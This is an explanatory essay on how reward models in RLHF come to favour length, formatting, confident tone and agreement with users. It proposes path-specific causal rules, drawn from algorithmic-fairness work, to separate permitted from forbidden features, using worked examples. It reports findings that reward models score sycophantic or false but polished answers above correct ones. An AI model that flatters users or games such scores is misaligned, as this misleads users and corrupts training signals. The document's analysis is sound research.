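# Path-specific causal effects as a rule for which response features a reward model may use

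## What does a reward model learn, and what counts as using the wrong feature?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use reward models as a stand-in for human judgment. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and a language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

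A reward model's scores often rise with features that have little to do with merit. Length is the best-known example, and others include bullet points, bold text, a confident tone, and agreement with what the user already believes. A rule against using such features is hard to define, because a longer answer may score higher because it is long or because the extra words contain something the reader needed. Researchers in algorithmic fairness faced the same difficulty with race and sex, and some responded with rules about causal paths, which allow a decision to depend on sex through some paths but not others. A path-specific effect is the part of an influence that travels only along the chosen paths. Whether such a rule could govern a reward model depends first on what reward models learn from their data.

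### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

To collect preference data, developers show a rater one prompt and two responses. The rater picks the better response, often on a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight grades with no midpoint, which rules out ties, but developers still reduced the grades to a binary signal before training. The reward model's training data therefore records which response the rater preferred but not the reason. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

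To turn such records into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. The logistic function, written σ, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A difference of zero gives a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the training loss is

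$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r_\theta$ is the score and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, which is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. If the chosen response is already 2 points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and training changes the parameters much more. Only differences matter here. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a score of −3 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it.

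The reward model can lower this loss by using any property of the text that helps predict the winner, whether raters valued that property or it only tended to accompany what they valued.

In the last step, the language model is called the policy. It generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model, because unrestrained optimization can produce nonsense that scores well. More simply, a developer can generate many responses and keep the top scorer (best-of-N selection), or use the reward model instead of human raters to label new preference pairs. In all of these uses, a small systematic bias in the score matters more than its size suggests, because it affects every selection.

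### A false answer that outscores a true one

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn. One response explains in two plain sentences that plants stop making chlorophyll as daylight decreases, which lets other pigments show. The other opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and falsely claims that scientists have recently discovered an autumn hormone that turns leaves red and purple. FsfairX, a 2024 reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher than the true one (−3.0312 versus −3.0468).

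That preference is weak. The score gap is 0.0156, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives the false answer a 50.4% chance of winning. But the true answer should win comfortably, and a developer who uses the scores to choose between these two will pick the false one every time. When Shinoda and colleagues build preference data from reward-model scores, they label the highest-scoring of five responses as preferred and the lowest as dispreferred, however small the gap between them.

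We can't infer much about the cause from a single pair, though. The false answer is longer than the true one, has more paragraphs, bold text and an exclamation mark, and includes some correct sentences about chlorophyll. Any of these might have offset the error about the hormone. Shinoda and colleagues attribute the ranking to the formatting. They have some support for this, because the ranking reverses when they suppress the neurons that track five style measures.

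### Biases in recent reward models

FsfairX is old by the standards of the field, but better reward models mostly still have the problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were close to the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth, based on the DeBERTa language model, was older and weaker.

To test agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The models agreed with the wrong user 23.7% to 63.3% of the time. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the strong models reached 58.3%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were unhedged than when they were hedged, and hedging a correct answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also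 found that scores vary with how closely a response resembles the typical output of particular language models. This correlation is weak on average, around 0.1, but for individual language models it reaches 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative.

Length is unusual because different reward models are biased in opposite directions. Fein and colleagues took grade-school math problems and compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, as the older literature would predict. Several of the newer models picked it less often. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

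*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) assembled human-judged pairs of responses in which stylistic cues conflict with the human choice. Five reward models agreed with the humans on between 20.3% and 50.7% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Four of the models date from 2024, but the newest, a small model from the Skywork series, still agreed on only 22.9%.

Reward models can also favor agreement in open-ended text. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia, compares 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt that contains a user's misconception. On a significant portion of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. A production system can also learn a feature that nobody would have thought to list. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the spread of goblin mentions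 in ChatGPT's replies to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same problem.

Some of a reward model's preference for longer responses comes from the raters. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, found that an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt. Language models used in place of human raters also tend to favor longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for such judges, when human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. A reward model that gives extra points for length may therefore be reproducing its raters' preferences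 accurately. Whether length is a wrong feature in that case depends on why the raters preferred longer responses, which the associations alone don't show.

### Routes from length to score

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some independent noise. People usually draw it as a graph of arrows from causes to effects. For example, a model could have three variables: the length of a response, its coverage (how many points it makes that the reader needed), and its score from the reward model. One arrow runs from length to coverage, since a longer response has room for more points. Another runs from coverage to score. A third runs directly from length to score, for any effect that word count itself has on the score. Coverage is a mediator, a variable on a causal path between a cause and an outcome.

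Suppose every extra 100 words adds one useful point to a response on average. Each useful point raises the score by 0.5, and every extra 100 words raises it by another 0.2 through length alone.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets everything downstream respond. Ordering a writer to produce 300 words is an intervention on length. Picking out the responses that happen to have 300 words is not, because those responses bring along whatever made them that long. The usual notation for an intervention is "do", and the total effect of going from 100 to 300 words is

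$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid do(L = 300)] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid do(L = 100)]$$

where $S$ is the score, $L$ the length and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over responses. Here it comes to 1.4. The direct effect is the change in score when length goes up and coverage stays where it was, which is 0.4. The indirect effect is the change when coverage moves as the extra length would have moved it while the direct arrow still carries the old length, and that is 1.0. They add up to the total because the example is linear. If a useful point were worth less in a long response than in a short one, the direct effect would depend on the level of coverage at which one measured it.

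A counterfactual question is about one particular case instead of an average. For example, what would a 300-word response that scored 2.1 have scored at 100 words? To answer this, we infer the response's noise from its observed values, set length to 100, and recompute coverage and score with the same noise. If the writer fit unusually many useful points into 300 words, say five, the 100-word version would also cover more points than is typical for its length.

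Shinoda and colleagues treat the response as the cause, the reward model's score as the outcome, and the neurons that track style as the mediator. In their account, an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison estimates a total effect, which combines the effects of all differences between two responses, by whatever route they reach the score.

A direct effect is one that doesn't pass through any other variable in the graph, so whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph for the true reward, meaning the quality that designers actually want, and calls a feature causally spurious if no arrow runs straight from it to that reward. Length is not spurious by this definition. The paper gives it a direct arrow, because a long answer can be more comprehensive, along with indirect paths through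 hedging and sycophancy. The three-variable graph above gives comprehensiveness its own node, so the same benefit is an indirect effect of length. Both graphs are legitimate, but blocking the direct path from length would remove the effect of padding in the three-variable graph and the benefit of comprehensiveness in the paper's graph. Any rule about paths therefore has to specify its variables first. On this view, a reward model goes wrong by using a forbidden path, and a permitted path can start from the same feature.

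### Why a correlation does not show the route

If we change the invented numbers so that coverage adds nothing to the score and each 100 words adds 0.7 directly, the average score at every length stays the same, and so does the total effect of 1.4. But all of that effect now comes from the words themselves, whereas most of it originally came from content. A plot of score against length can slope upward just as steeply even when length has no effect on the score. This can happen if the score depends on accuracy and well-informed writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate. Padding an answer would then not raise its score.

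Fein and colleagues describe some newer reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, as overcorrected because they tend to mark down correct math answers for being wordy. Yet Skywork-Llama-8B's scores on a broad benchmark correlate positively with length (0.267). Fein and colleagues don't treat the two findings as a puzzle, and the difference between math problems and general prompts may explain some of the contrast. But we would also expect this pattern if longer responses in the benchmark tend to contain more of value, since the math test holds correctness fixed and adds only words. Someone who saw only the correlation would have concluded that the model needed a length penalty.

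A reward model can also appear to use other style features that it ignores. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controls for the model and the prompt. On data like these, a reward model that penalized flattery and ignored length would still appear to favor long answers.

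Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't fix this. As Lamparth and colleagues explain, many different reward functions fit the same preference data however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. A rater's choice records which response won, and a response can win by either route. Telling the routes apart requires other information, such as responses edited to change the wording but not the content, or assumptions about which arrows the graph contains.

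## How does counterfactual fairness separate permitted from forbidden paths?

In the fall of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.3% of male applicants to graduate study and 34.6% of female applicants. But departments made the decisions, and each admitted men and women at roughly the same rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) use the case in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* to explain why a fairness rule may need to distinguish between causal paths. Sex influenced admission through the choice of department, and many analysts would accept that path while rejecting a direct one from sex to the decision. Response length raises the same problem, with coverage in place of department.

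### Changing the attribute everywhere

The original definition of counterfactual fairness makes no exception for department choice. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for every prediction $y$ and every alternative value $a'$,

$$\Pr\big(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a\big) = \Pr\big(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a\big)$$

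Here $a$ is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, such as race or sex, $x$ is everything else we observe about them, and the subscript on the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is the value the attribute is set to. Both sides describe the same person, but on the right the attribute changes to $a'$ and everything downstream of it changes accordingly, while the person's noise stays the same.

Requiring equal averages would be weaker than counterfactual fairness, which applies to each person. Loftus and colleagues describe a rule that favors half of the population only if they belong to group A and the other half only if they belong to group B. Switching everyone's group reverses each person's decision but leaves the overall rate of positive decisions at one half.

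Withholding the protected attribute from a model doesn't achieve counterfactual fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car will overcharge them. In a linear version of the example, a fair predictor needs race as an input so that it can subtract the part of the preference for red cars that comes from race, leaving the part that comes from aggressiveness.

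Kusner and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influenced all of these, so they used only the part of the exam scores and earlier grades that race and sex could not explain. This raised the root mean squared error from 0.873 with every feature to 0.918. Dropping only race and sex from the inputs gave an error of 0.894, but those predictions still changed when the researchers changed a student's race in their simulated model. The fair predictions were only slightly less accurate, although the researchers measured accuracy against grades they considered biased.

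At Berkeley, the same definition would rule out the influence of sex on department choice along with any direct discrimination.

### Letting only some arrows carry the change

In a supplement to the paper, Kusner and colleagues give a path-dependent version. The designer lists the unfair paths, holds every variable outside those paths at its observed value, and then changes the attribute. Loftus and colleagues write a similar rule as a nested counterfactual, which takes other counterfactuals as inputs. Their graph adds to the Berkeley case a funding source that depends on the applicant's sex and department.

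The following numbers are invented. Let $A$ be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $D$ the competitiveness of the chosen department, $F$ the applicant's funding and $\hat{Y}$ the admission score:

$$D = 4 + 2A + U_D, \qquad F = 10 - D - 3A + U_F, \qquad \hat{Y} = 50 - 4D + 2F - 5A$$

Women choose more competitive departments, receive 3 points less funding than men in the same department, and directly lose 5 points on their score. The university permits any influence that starts with the choice of department. It forbids the direct path from sex to score and the path from sex directly to funding and then to score.

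For example, a woman applied to a department with competitiveness 7 and has funding of 2. Her score is 50 − 28 + 4 − 5 = 21. Her noise terms must be $U_D = 1$ and $U_F = 2$, because only those values reproduce what we observe. We test the score for path-specific fairness by passing "man" along the forbidden arrows and leaving "woman" on the permitted one.

| Arrow | What it carries | Value |
|---|---|---|
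| Sex → department | Her actual sex | Woman |
| Department → funding | The department she actually chose | 7 |
| Department → score | The department she actually chose | 7 |
| Sex → funding | The alternative sex | Man |
| Sex → score | The alternative sex | Man |
| Funding → score | Funding recomputed from the inputs above | 5 |

Funding comes to 10 − 7 − 0 + 2 = 5, and the score to 50 − 28 + 10 − 0 = 32. In the notation of Loftus and colleagues, with $a$ for her actual sex and $a'$ for the alternative, we have computed

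$$\hat{Y}\big(a',\, F(a', D(a)),\, D(a)\big)$$

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. $D(a)$ is the department she chose as a woman. $F(a', D(a))$ is the funding she would have received in that department if the funder had treated her as a man. The whole expression is the score she would have received if the admissions office had also treated her as a man. Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires this score to equal her actual score. The scoring rule fails because the two scores, 32 and 21, differ.

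If we had changed her sex along every path, she would have chosen a department with competitiveness 5, received funding of 7 and scored 44. The total gap is therefore 23 points, of which 11 come through forbidden paths and 12 through permitted ones. Full counterfactual fairness would require the university to remove all 23.

The supplement's version gives the same answer in this example because department lies on no forbidden path. The two versions can disagree when a variable lies on a forbidden path and also affects the outcome through a permitted one. Under the supplement's version, that variable changes, and the change affects the outcome through both paths. A nested counterfactual can use the variable's new value on the forbidden path and its old value on the permitted path.

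### Pearl's general form

The idea of changing a cause along chosen paths predates its use in machine learning. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, takes one example from a 1996 American court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl reads "everything else" as the qualifications the person had under their actual sex. This reading gives the natural direct effect, which is the effect of changing the cause while keeping the mediators at the values they would have had without the change.

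Pearl then generalizes from the direct path to any selection of paths. Let $g$ be the set of arrows that make up the selected paths. Each variable has an equation $f_i$ that computes it from its direct causes $pa_i$ and noise $u$. Pearl replaces that equation with

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i^*(\bar{g}),\; u\big)$$

Causes that reach a variable by an arrow in $g$, written $pa_i(g)$, vary as usual. Its other causes, $pa_i^*(\bar{g})$, stay at the values they would have had under the reference value of the original cause. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the original cause in this altered model.

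In the admissions example, $g$ contains the arrows from sex to funding, from funding to score and from sex to score, and the reference value is "woman". Department stays fixed at 7, so the equations become $F = 5 - 3A$ and $\hat{Y} = 22 + 2F - 5A$. Changing $A$ from 1 to 0 raises funding from 2 to 5 and the score from 21 to 32, the same 11 points.

Pearl's definition switches off individual inputs to an equation instead of fixing whole variables. Holding funding constant would also have blocked the permitted influence of department, which passes through funding. He notes that estimating path-specific effects from data requires much stricter conditions than estimating direct or indirect effects.

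### From a definition to a predictor

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables, whereas the others label paths. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if some path runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Marking department as resolving in the example gives the same division as above. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice.

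They call this the skeptical viewpoint, since every path is suspect until a resolving variable justifies it. A benevolent designer would instead allow every path except those that pass through a named proxy, such as a person's name standing in for race. The default matters a great deal when nobody can list all the paths. A reward model built on the benevolent default would have allowed goblins as a feature until someone noticed them.

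Kilbertus and colleagues also show that a predictor often has to use the attribute to remove its influence. In the admissions example, adding 6 points for women and dropping the 5-point penalty gives $50 - 4D + 2F + 6A$, which is 32 for our applicant. The 6 points cancel the points she loses because of the funding gap. A linear score that could not use sex would have to ignore funding, and would also lose the permitted influence of department on funding.

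Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as a path-specific effect and remove it while fitting the model. They look for the probability distribution closest to the observed one that keeps the forbidden effect between two chosen bounds, which can both be zero. New applicants still come from the observed, unfair distribution, so discrimination affects their observed funding. The method therefore averages over such variables when it makes a prediction. Our applicant won 2 points more funding than was typical, and she would lose the 4 points of score that this extra funding is worth.

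That loss of information is the main complaint in Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*. They correct the affected variable and keep using it. First they estimate the applicant's noise terms, and then they recompute her funding with the protected attribute at its baseline value along the forbidden arrows. Her funding becomes 5 and her score 32, so she keeps the credit for her extra 2 points. (Readers who compare these papers should watch the notation. Both Nabi and Shpitser and Chiappa and Gillam write $a'$ for the baseline, whereas Loftus and colleagues write it for the alternative.)

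Chiappa and Gillam seem to have the stronger argument if the model is right. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the 3-point funding gap, and any error in that estimate directly changes every woman's score.

### Can a path rule make everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make the most serious technical criticism of these rules in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that policies satisfying several causal definitions of fairness, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness, are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some other feasible policy would give every decision maker in a broad class a better result.

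In their example, a college can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. Preparation also affects test scores and determines whether an admitted student graduates. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. It forbids the path from race to opportunities to test scores to the decision, because that path may reflect access to test coaching.

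In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied this rule was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission. Other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

Under the rule, the highest chance of admission that any applicant has must equal the average chance across the test scores that applicant might have had if their race had been different. If every score is possible, the average can be that high only if every score gives the same chance, which makes admission a lottery.

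This collapse has exceptions. If changing race shifted every test score by the same number of points, the college could use a separate cutoff for each group and still satisfy the rule. The invented funding gap above is a constant shift like this, so correcting it left a usable score. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare. The argument for a lottery also doesn't apply to versions of the rule that compare averages over broader groups of applicants, though policies that satisfy those versions are typically still dominated.

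The dominance theorem assumes that the decision makers agree about which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each racial group, and that they differ only in how much they value diversity. It also assumes that their utilities vary continuously across applicants. "Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions form a negligible set among all possible distributions of applicants.

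A defender of path rules can reply that these utilities count only results. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguish procedural justice, which concerns how a decision is reached, from substantive justice, which concerns the outcome. Someone who thinks it wrong to reject applicants because of their race will not change their mind on learning that doing so raises graduation rates. This position is reasonable, but a defender who takes it still accepts that path rules produce worse results by these measures. Kusner and colleagues suggest another reply when they argue that the outcome itself can carry past discrimination. If prejudice makes some borrowers more likely to default, a lender who predicts defaults perfectly will reproduce the prejudice, so a policy that scores worse on such an outcome may not be worse.

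Neither reply helps much with reward models, because nobody thinks style features have a right to equal treatment. Designers block these features to get better answers, so a rule that produced worse ones would defeat its purpose. It matters more to designers whether the theorem still holds when they assign no value to the blocked path.

Which paths to permit depends on what the designer can observe. In the college example, test scores don't affect graduation, so a committee that cares about graduation already places no value on coaching. The dominance result still holds because the committee can't observe preparation. A higher score is evidence of preparation, and blocking the path removes some of that evidence.

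Suppose instead that the committee could observe applicants' preparation and cared about nothing else. Changing race along the forbidden path would then alter an applicant's test score but not their value to the college. Admitting everyone above a single cutoff for preparation would satisfy the rule and also be the best available policy, so the college would lose nothing by blocking the path. The theorem's conditions exclude this case because they require an applicant's utilities under the actual and the altered race to have a joint density, and two numbers that are always equal can't have one. This is an inference from the paper's conditions, not one of its theorems.

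A reward model reads the whole response, so in principle it resembles the second committee. In practice, it may judge accuracy poorly. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, length is useful evidence, and blocking it will make the model's scores somewhat less accurate, even though length has no value in itself.

*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the total loss in predictive accuracy into a part for each causal path, so designers can compare how much accuracy they lose by restricting each one. On several real datasets, fairness and accuracy were almost always in tension.

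### Who decides which paths are forbidden?

Every method described so far requires someone to label the paths first, and the labels can't be read from the causal graph. They are open to dispute even in the Berkeley case. Loftus and colleagues say that treating department choice as the applicant's own free decision is a judgment. The researchers who first analyzed the admissions data in 1975 wrote that women "are shunted by their socialisation and education" toward more crowded and less well funded fields. Someone who accepts that account could forbid the path through department while accepting the same causal graph as those who permit it.

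The same path can also be permitted in one setting and forbidden in another. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate when hiring construction workers but not when hiring accountants, although the graph from sex to test result to hiring is the same for both jobs. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes labeling variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

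Anti-discrimination law settles some of these questions for employers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) connects path labels to two doctrines in American employment law. Read causally, disparate treatment doctrine forbids a direct effect of the protected attribute. Disparate impact doctrine allows some variables that correlate with the attribute if they are relevant enough to the business, an exception called business necessity. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) leaves the user to decide which effects qualify as business necessity.

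That paper also limits the influence of a permitted path. An effect outside the business-necessity set must be zero in the predictions, and an effect inside it must be as large in the predictions as in the true outcome. Applied to a reward model, the second requirement would mean that coverage may raise the score only as much as it improves the answer, so a model could still be wrong by giving a permitted path too much weight.

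Data can't determine which paths are permitted, and often can't determine the causal graph either. Kilbertus and colleagues show that two causal graphs from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro can produce the same joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction. No test based only on that distribution can tell the graphs apart, even though the best predictor shows unresolved discrimination in only one of them when the same variable is marked as resolving in both.

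The objection is correct, but it is not a good reason to avoid path rules, because a designer who penalizes all length or leaves the reward model alone has also decided which influences are acceptable. Loftus and colleagues argue that writing down the graph and the labels at least exposes the assumptions to criticism. The designer of a reward model will have to defend the labels with little legal guidance, since no statute specifies how a longer answer may be better.

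## How would the rule be written for a reward model?

No other variable in the admissions graph causes the applicant's sex, so a designer can follow each path forward from sex and decide whether to permit it. But response length is in the middle of its graph, with other variables causing it. A response is long because the writer made an extra point, gave an example or repeated the conclusion, and the reader may have wanted some of those additions.

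Kusner and colleagues argue that a set of protected attributes should normally include the causes of those attributes, so a rule that covers a person's race should also cover their mother's race. This principle fits length much less well, because the number of useful points in a response is one cause of its length. A rule that covered length would then have to cover useful points too, and the score could no longer depend on content.

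If we start further back and treat the writer's choices as the protected attribute, full counterfactual fairness is too strict. According to Kusner and colleagues, the most straightforward way to satisfy it is to use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. The writer's choices affect everything in the response, so the reward model could use little besides the prompt. A score based on the prompt alone would be the same for every response to that prompt, so a reward model needs a rule about particular paths.

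Length is easier to intervene on than a person's race or sex, because anyone can ask a writer to be brief. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that nobody can run a randomized trial on race or sex, and that it is hard even to say what such an intervention would mean.

### Two readings of a forbidden path

The following graph has four variables. $A$ is the instruction to the writer, 1 for "write in detail" and 0 for "write briefly". $K$ is the number of useful points in the response, $L$ its length in sentences and $Y$ its score. The instruction affects both the points and the length, the points affect the length, and points and length both affect the score. (In the earlier three-variable graph, the arrow ran from length to coverage, which suits a writer who has to fill a set number of words. Here the writer first decides what to say, so the arrow runs the other way.)

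On one reading, the rule forbids paths that start at length. For example, a rater sees a long answer, gets the impression that it took a lot of effort, and rates it higher. The path length → impression of effort → label is forbidden regardless of why the response is long. The rule against proxies in Kilbertus and colleagues is similar. It requires predictions to have the same distribution whatever value we give the proxy, which here is length. A designer who wants a less strict rule can permit some paths from length, such as the one through reading time.

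On the other reading, the rule forbids paths that start at the writer's choices and pass through length. The graph has two such paths. Along $A \to L \to Y$, the instruction adds padding, meaning words that make no point. Along $A \to K \to L \to Y$, the instruction adds a point, which takes more words to make. A designer can forbid the first path and permit the second. A rule that starts at length can't separate them, because both reach the score through the same final arrow, $L \to Y$.

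### The rater's judgment and the model's computation

$Y$ can stand for two different scores, the one implied by the raters' choices and the one the reward model computes. The arrows from $A$ to $K$ and $L$ describe how the response was written, so they are the same whoever judges it. The arrows into $Y$ describe the judging, so the raters and the reward model each have their own.

The fairness papers distinguish the outcome from the prediction, and Kusner and colleagues give each its own symbol. Papers on reward models often draw a single graph whose last node could stand for either.

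The causal graph for human raters does seem to include an arrow from length to score. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports how often people preferred GPT-4's answers to a benchmark's reference answers. Concise answers won 10.81% of the time and detailed ones 61.61%. With AdapAlpaca, an adjusted comparison meant to separate length from content quality, the figures were 29.56% and 56.02%. The gap shrinks by about half, which suggests that raters respond to both length and content. But the reference answers differ between the two comparisons, so the drop doesn't measure the strength of the length path.

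A reward model can have a causal path from length to score even when length doesn't affect its raters' preferences. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both content quality and response length. The simulated human preference depends only on quality. The reward model gets a noisy measure of quality and an exact measure of length, and it learns to give length some weight. Adding words therefore raises the score.

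An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose quality and length each equal engagement plus independent noise, and the measure of quality adds more independent noise. Engagement and each noise term have a variance of 1. If each unit of true quality raises the rater's preference by 2 points, the best linear prediction of that preference adds 1.2 points per unit of measured quality and 0.4 per unit of length. With a perfect measure of quality, the weights would be 2 and 0. Length gets a positive weight in the first case because it helps predict true quality when the measure is noisy.

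Blocking a path therefore means different things for the raters and the reward model. For the raters, it means asking what they would have chosen if length had not impressed them. Designers can change the raters' instructions or show them responses of similar length, but they can only estimate the answer for existing labels. For the model, it means changing a computation, and designers can run the changed version and read the new score.

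*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an idea of what a path looks like inside a model. It traces the internal connections that carry a language model's judgment, and finds a shared core that evaluates and a separate branch for the required answer format. On one pair of sentences, pushing the model's activations along a single direction changed its rating from 3 to 4. Researchers can interrupt connections like these and measure the effect, but they still have to work out whether a given connection carries padding or content.

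Changing the model also doesn't change the labels. When Shinoda and colleagues fix the neurons that track style, the rest of the network keeps the weights it learned from raters who may have been swayed by length. It seems best to define the right score by what should influence a rater's judgment, since that is what the rule is about, and then to check the model's computation against that score.

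### The permitted-path score

Suppose the designer forbids only padding. For a response written under instruction $a$, and a reference value $a^*$ for the forbidden path, the permitted-path score is

$$S_{\text{perm}} = Y\big(K(a),\; L(a^*, K(a))\big)$$

Here $K(a)$ is the number of points the writer actually made. $L(a^*, K(a))$ is the length the response would have had with those same points if the writer had padded only as much as under $a^*$. The score is the one the judge would give a response with those points and that length.

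Chiappa and Gillam describe a recursive rule, due to Ilya Shpitser, that builds such expressions for other graphs. It starts at the outcome and works backward through the arrows. Wherever an arrow leaves $A$, the rule uses one value of $A$ if the arrow belongs to the selected path and the other value if it doesn't. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) gives the formula for a graph with two mediators in order, which has the same shape as this one. That formula changes the attribute only along the forbidden path, to measure the unfair effect. The permitted-path score instead holds the forbidden path at the reference value while everything else keeps its actual value.

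For a pair of responses, we subtract one permitted-path score from the other and apply the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(S_{\text{perm}}(y_1) - S_{\text{perm}}(y_2)\big)$$

Both responses need the same reference value, and how to choose it is a separate problem.

This step assumes that length adds to each response's score regardless of the other response. But raters see two responses side by side, so they may respond to the difference in length instead. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) models the effect of length on a GPT-4 judge with a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that levels off as the difference in length grows. With a coefficient of 1, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 0.76, and a response two standard deviations longer gains 0.96. If each response had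 its own length bonus, the second figure would have to be twice the first. A designer who forbids the whole effect can set it to zero, as Dubois and colleagues do, but one who permits part of it can only approximate that part with a single score per response.

### A worked example

Let a brief response make 3 useful points and a detailed one 4. Each point takes one sentence, and the instruction to write in detail also adds two sentences of padding. The judge gives 2 points for each useful point and 0.5 for each sentence:

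$$K = 3 + A, \qquad L = K + 2A, \qquad Y = 2K + 0.5L$$

The brief response has 3 sentences and scores 7.5. The detailed one has 6 and scores 11, so the total effect of the instruction is 3.5. Of this, 2 comes from the extra point itself ($A \to K \to Y$), 0.5 from the sentence needed to make it ($A \to K \to L \to Y$), and 1 from the padding ($A \to L \to Y$).

| Treatment of the detailed response | Points | Length used | Score | Lead over the brief response | Chance of winning |
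|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 4 | 6 | 11 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Padding blocked | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Length fixed at 3 | 4 | 3 | 9.5 | 2 | 88% |

To block the padding, we keep the 4 points and ask how long the response would have been under the brief instruction, which is 4 sentences. Since the model is linear, we could also subtract the forbidden effect from the original score, 11 − 1 = 10, as Chiappa and Gillam do in their linear case. Fixing length at 3 removes another half point, the credit for the sentence that the fourth point needed. (A designer who forbids that credit as a path effect, while still permitting $A \to K \to Y$, makes $K$ a recanting witness, a variable that has to take two values at once.)

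The two corrections rank responses in the same order here because both scores rise only with the number of useful points. They can disagree when the responses also differ in other ways. Suppose the detailed response also contains an error that lowers both its scores by 2.2. It still beats the brief response by 0.3 with padding blocked, but loses by 0.2 with length fixed.

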